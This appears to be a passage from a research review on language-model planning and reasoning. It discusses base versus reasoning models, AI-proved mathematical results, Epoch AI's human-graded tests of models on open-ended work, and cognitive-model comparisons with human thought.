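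Later work suggests that text prediction supplies more of what reasoning requires than those scores implied. A base model, which has had only the first stage of training, already adapts its internal representation of a renamed action as it processes the text. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) found that base models and reasoning models differ most at points where the base model's predictions are uncertain. Correcting a few tokens at those points could restore the reasoning. With these corrections, tokens concerned with planning the rest of the solution became 17 times as likely.

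"Planning" here means deciding how to continue an answer, not solving a planning problem as elsewhere in this report. The result still makes it less likely that training for reasoning creates the ability to plan from scratch. Base models seem able to produce many of the right reasoning steps but often choose badly between them. That is still a failure to plan, so Collins and colleagues were right about the models they tested, though they may have overestimated how much those models lacked.

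### New mathematics and checkable answers

The best evidence that training on checkable answers teaches models to do more than reproduce stored solutions comes from mathematics. Any planning test may resemble something in the training data. Unsolved mathematical problems largely avoid this weakness, because there was no known solution to copy.

In May 2026, an OpenAI reasoning model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten more major problems. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) singles out two of them. One was the first example of a non-sofic group, an algebraic structure that finite rearrangements can't approximate. The other concerns colouring every line between a set of points so that no triangle has sides of a single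 colour. With two colours, this becomes impossible at six points. The new proof shows that the number of points at which it becomes impossible grows faster than exponentially with the number of colours. Gowers hadn't necessarily expected to see that problem solved in his lifetime.

Retrieval in the ordinary sense can't explain these results. Kambhampati could reply that the models combined familiar steps until the result passed a check. That may be true, but mathematicians also build new proofs largely from known methods. If combining familiar steps can solve problems that experts had failed to solve, it is much more powerful than the word "retrieval" suggests.

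These successes show that a model can do something new, but to measure robustness we would also need to know how many problems it tried and failed to solve. Gowers points out that models work so fast that they would have produced far more results if they were better than all humans at every part of mathematics.

Gowers also observed that nearly all of the models' most famous results were counterexamples, although they had proved difficult statements too. He doesn't think this settles what models are good at, partly because it isn't always clear what counts as a counterexample. For example, proving that every large enough odd number is the sum of three primes could technically be described as finding one, since it produces a number beyond which there are no exceptions, but nobody proves the theorem by searching for that number. Gowers expected his post to become out of date quickly, so the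 pattern may already have changed.

If the pattern was real, a comparison with planning may explain it. Finding a counterexample is like finding a valid plan, because one object with the right properties settles the question and a solver can try many. Showing that no counterexample exists is more like showing that no shorter plan exists, which requires ruling out every alternative. Training that rewards correct final answers may suit finding examples better than ruling them out. The comparison isn't exact, because a proposed counterexample can be very hard to verify, as when the task is to prove that a particular group is non-sofic.

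Models do less well when nobody can write a simple check for the answer. The research group Epoch AI gave models tasks from its own work and had people grade the results. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) covers tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects, on which Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in a second round in November, none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

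The retrieval view predicts that models will reuse ideas, but such reuse is weak evidence for the view, because people also reuse ideas and Epoch's employees set a high standard of comparison. The models' reliance on a first attempt is more informative, because the same kinds of model revise constantly when they work on a puzzle, where it is clear whether a plan reaches the goal. They may have learned to look for errors that a checker would catch, but not to notice when correct research is dull. Missing context could also explain some of the failures, since an employee knows a great deal about what colleagues want.

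In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. The planning results partly agree with this. Gemini 3.1 Pro can match a leading classical planner on formal puzzles but often failed on everyday problems with hidden restrictions, though its score on the everyday problems depends on how strictly the judges mark. Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch's tasks, although they are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, so progress on open-ended work needn't follow progress on benchmarks.

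### Whether models work as people do

Many different processes can produce the same correct plan, so a correct plan is very weak evidence of the process behind it. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon faced this problem when they wrote early programs to simulate human problem solving, so they asked people to think aloud and compared what they said with the programs' steps. Psychologists still test such theories against detailed human data. In *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents*, Liu, Arumugam and colleagues (2026) explain that a cognitive model should receive the same inputs as people and produce the same outputs, including choices and reaction times.

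They also suggest that reasoning models' written working may be a version of thinking aloud. If so, researchers could compare it directly with human reports. Kambhampati's evidence is a strong reason for caution, because the working may resemble human thought only in style. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that the model behind the unit distance result reasons as a human would and that anyone could look at its working. But OpenAI published a summary that two experts had rewritten with the help of another OpenAI model. Outsiders can check the proof, but they can't use that summary to check how the model reached it.

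Joshua Tenenbaum, a researcher on the 2022 study, now mainly emphasizes process. In *Language Is Not All You Need* (2026), he argues that human intelligence begins with an ability to model the world and choose actions. Children have this ability before they can speak, and language then extends it. Mice have a simpler form of it without language. He thinks AI developers have the order backwards when they start with language and hope that a model of the world will emerge.

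Tenenbaum supports this partly with the uneven abilities of language models. GPT-5.2 scored 100% on a difficult mathematics contest for American high school students, but less than 75% on one for third and fourth graders. Such examples quickly become outdated. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, describes Claude Fable 5.2 as still uneven, but no longer because of simple errors. This is one experienced user's impression, although it fits the rapid improvement on formal puzzles. Tenenbaum also expects models to handle situations outside their training data poorly and unpredictably. The best scores on renamed puzzles and unfamiliar games are evidence against this, at least for those kinds of problem.

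His case about human thinking doesn't depend on language models failing. In one experiment, people read descriptions of red and yellow blocks stacked on a table and judged whether more red or yellow blocks would fall off if someone bumped the table. A language model turned each description into a small program that simulated the blocks. The average result from several such programs predicted people's judgments almost as well as an earlier system had predicted judgments about pictures. In another experiment, people judged the strength of players in contests such as tug-of-war after learning something unexpected, for example that one player had just had an energy drink. A system that built a new model of each situation came closer to people's answers than a language model did on its own.

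Matching people's uncertain judgments is better evidence of a shared process than matching their correct answers, because a system that worked differently would probably be unsure about different things. But this evidence is still indirect. Tenenbaum says that researchers wrote part of the code for the most accurate models by hand, and that it is still an open question whether the brain works this way. The experiments also involve judging a situation rather than finding a long series of actions.

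Besides comparing people's and models' scores on the same renamed puzzles, researchers could test whether a model's written reasoning gets longer before the moves where people pause, and whether the model makes the same illegal moves as people. They would also need to alter the reasoning at those points to find out whether it affects the plan. A model could match people's scores but fail all of these tests, and it would still be a good planner.
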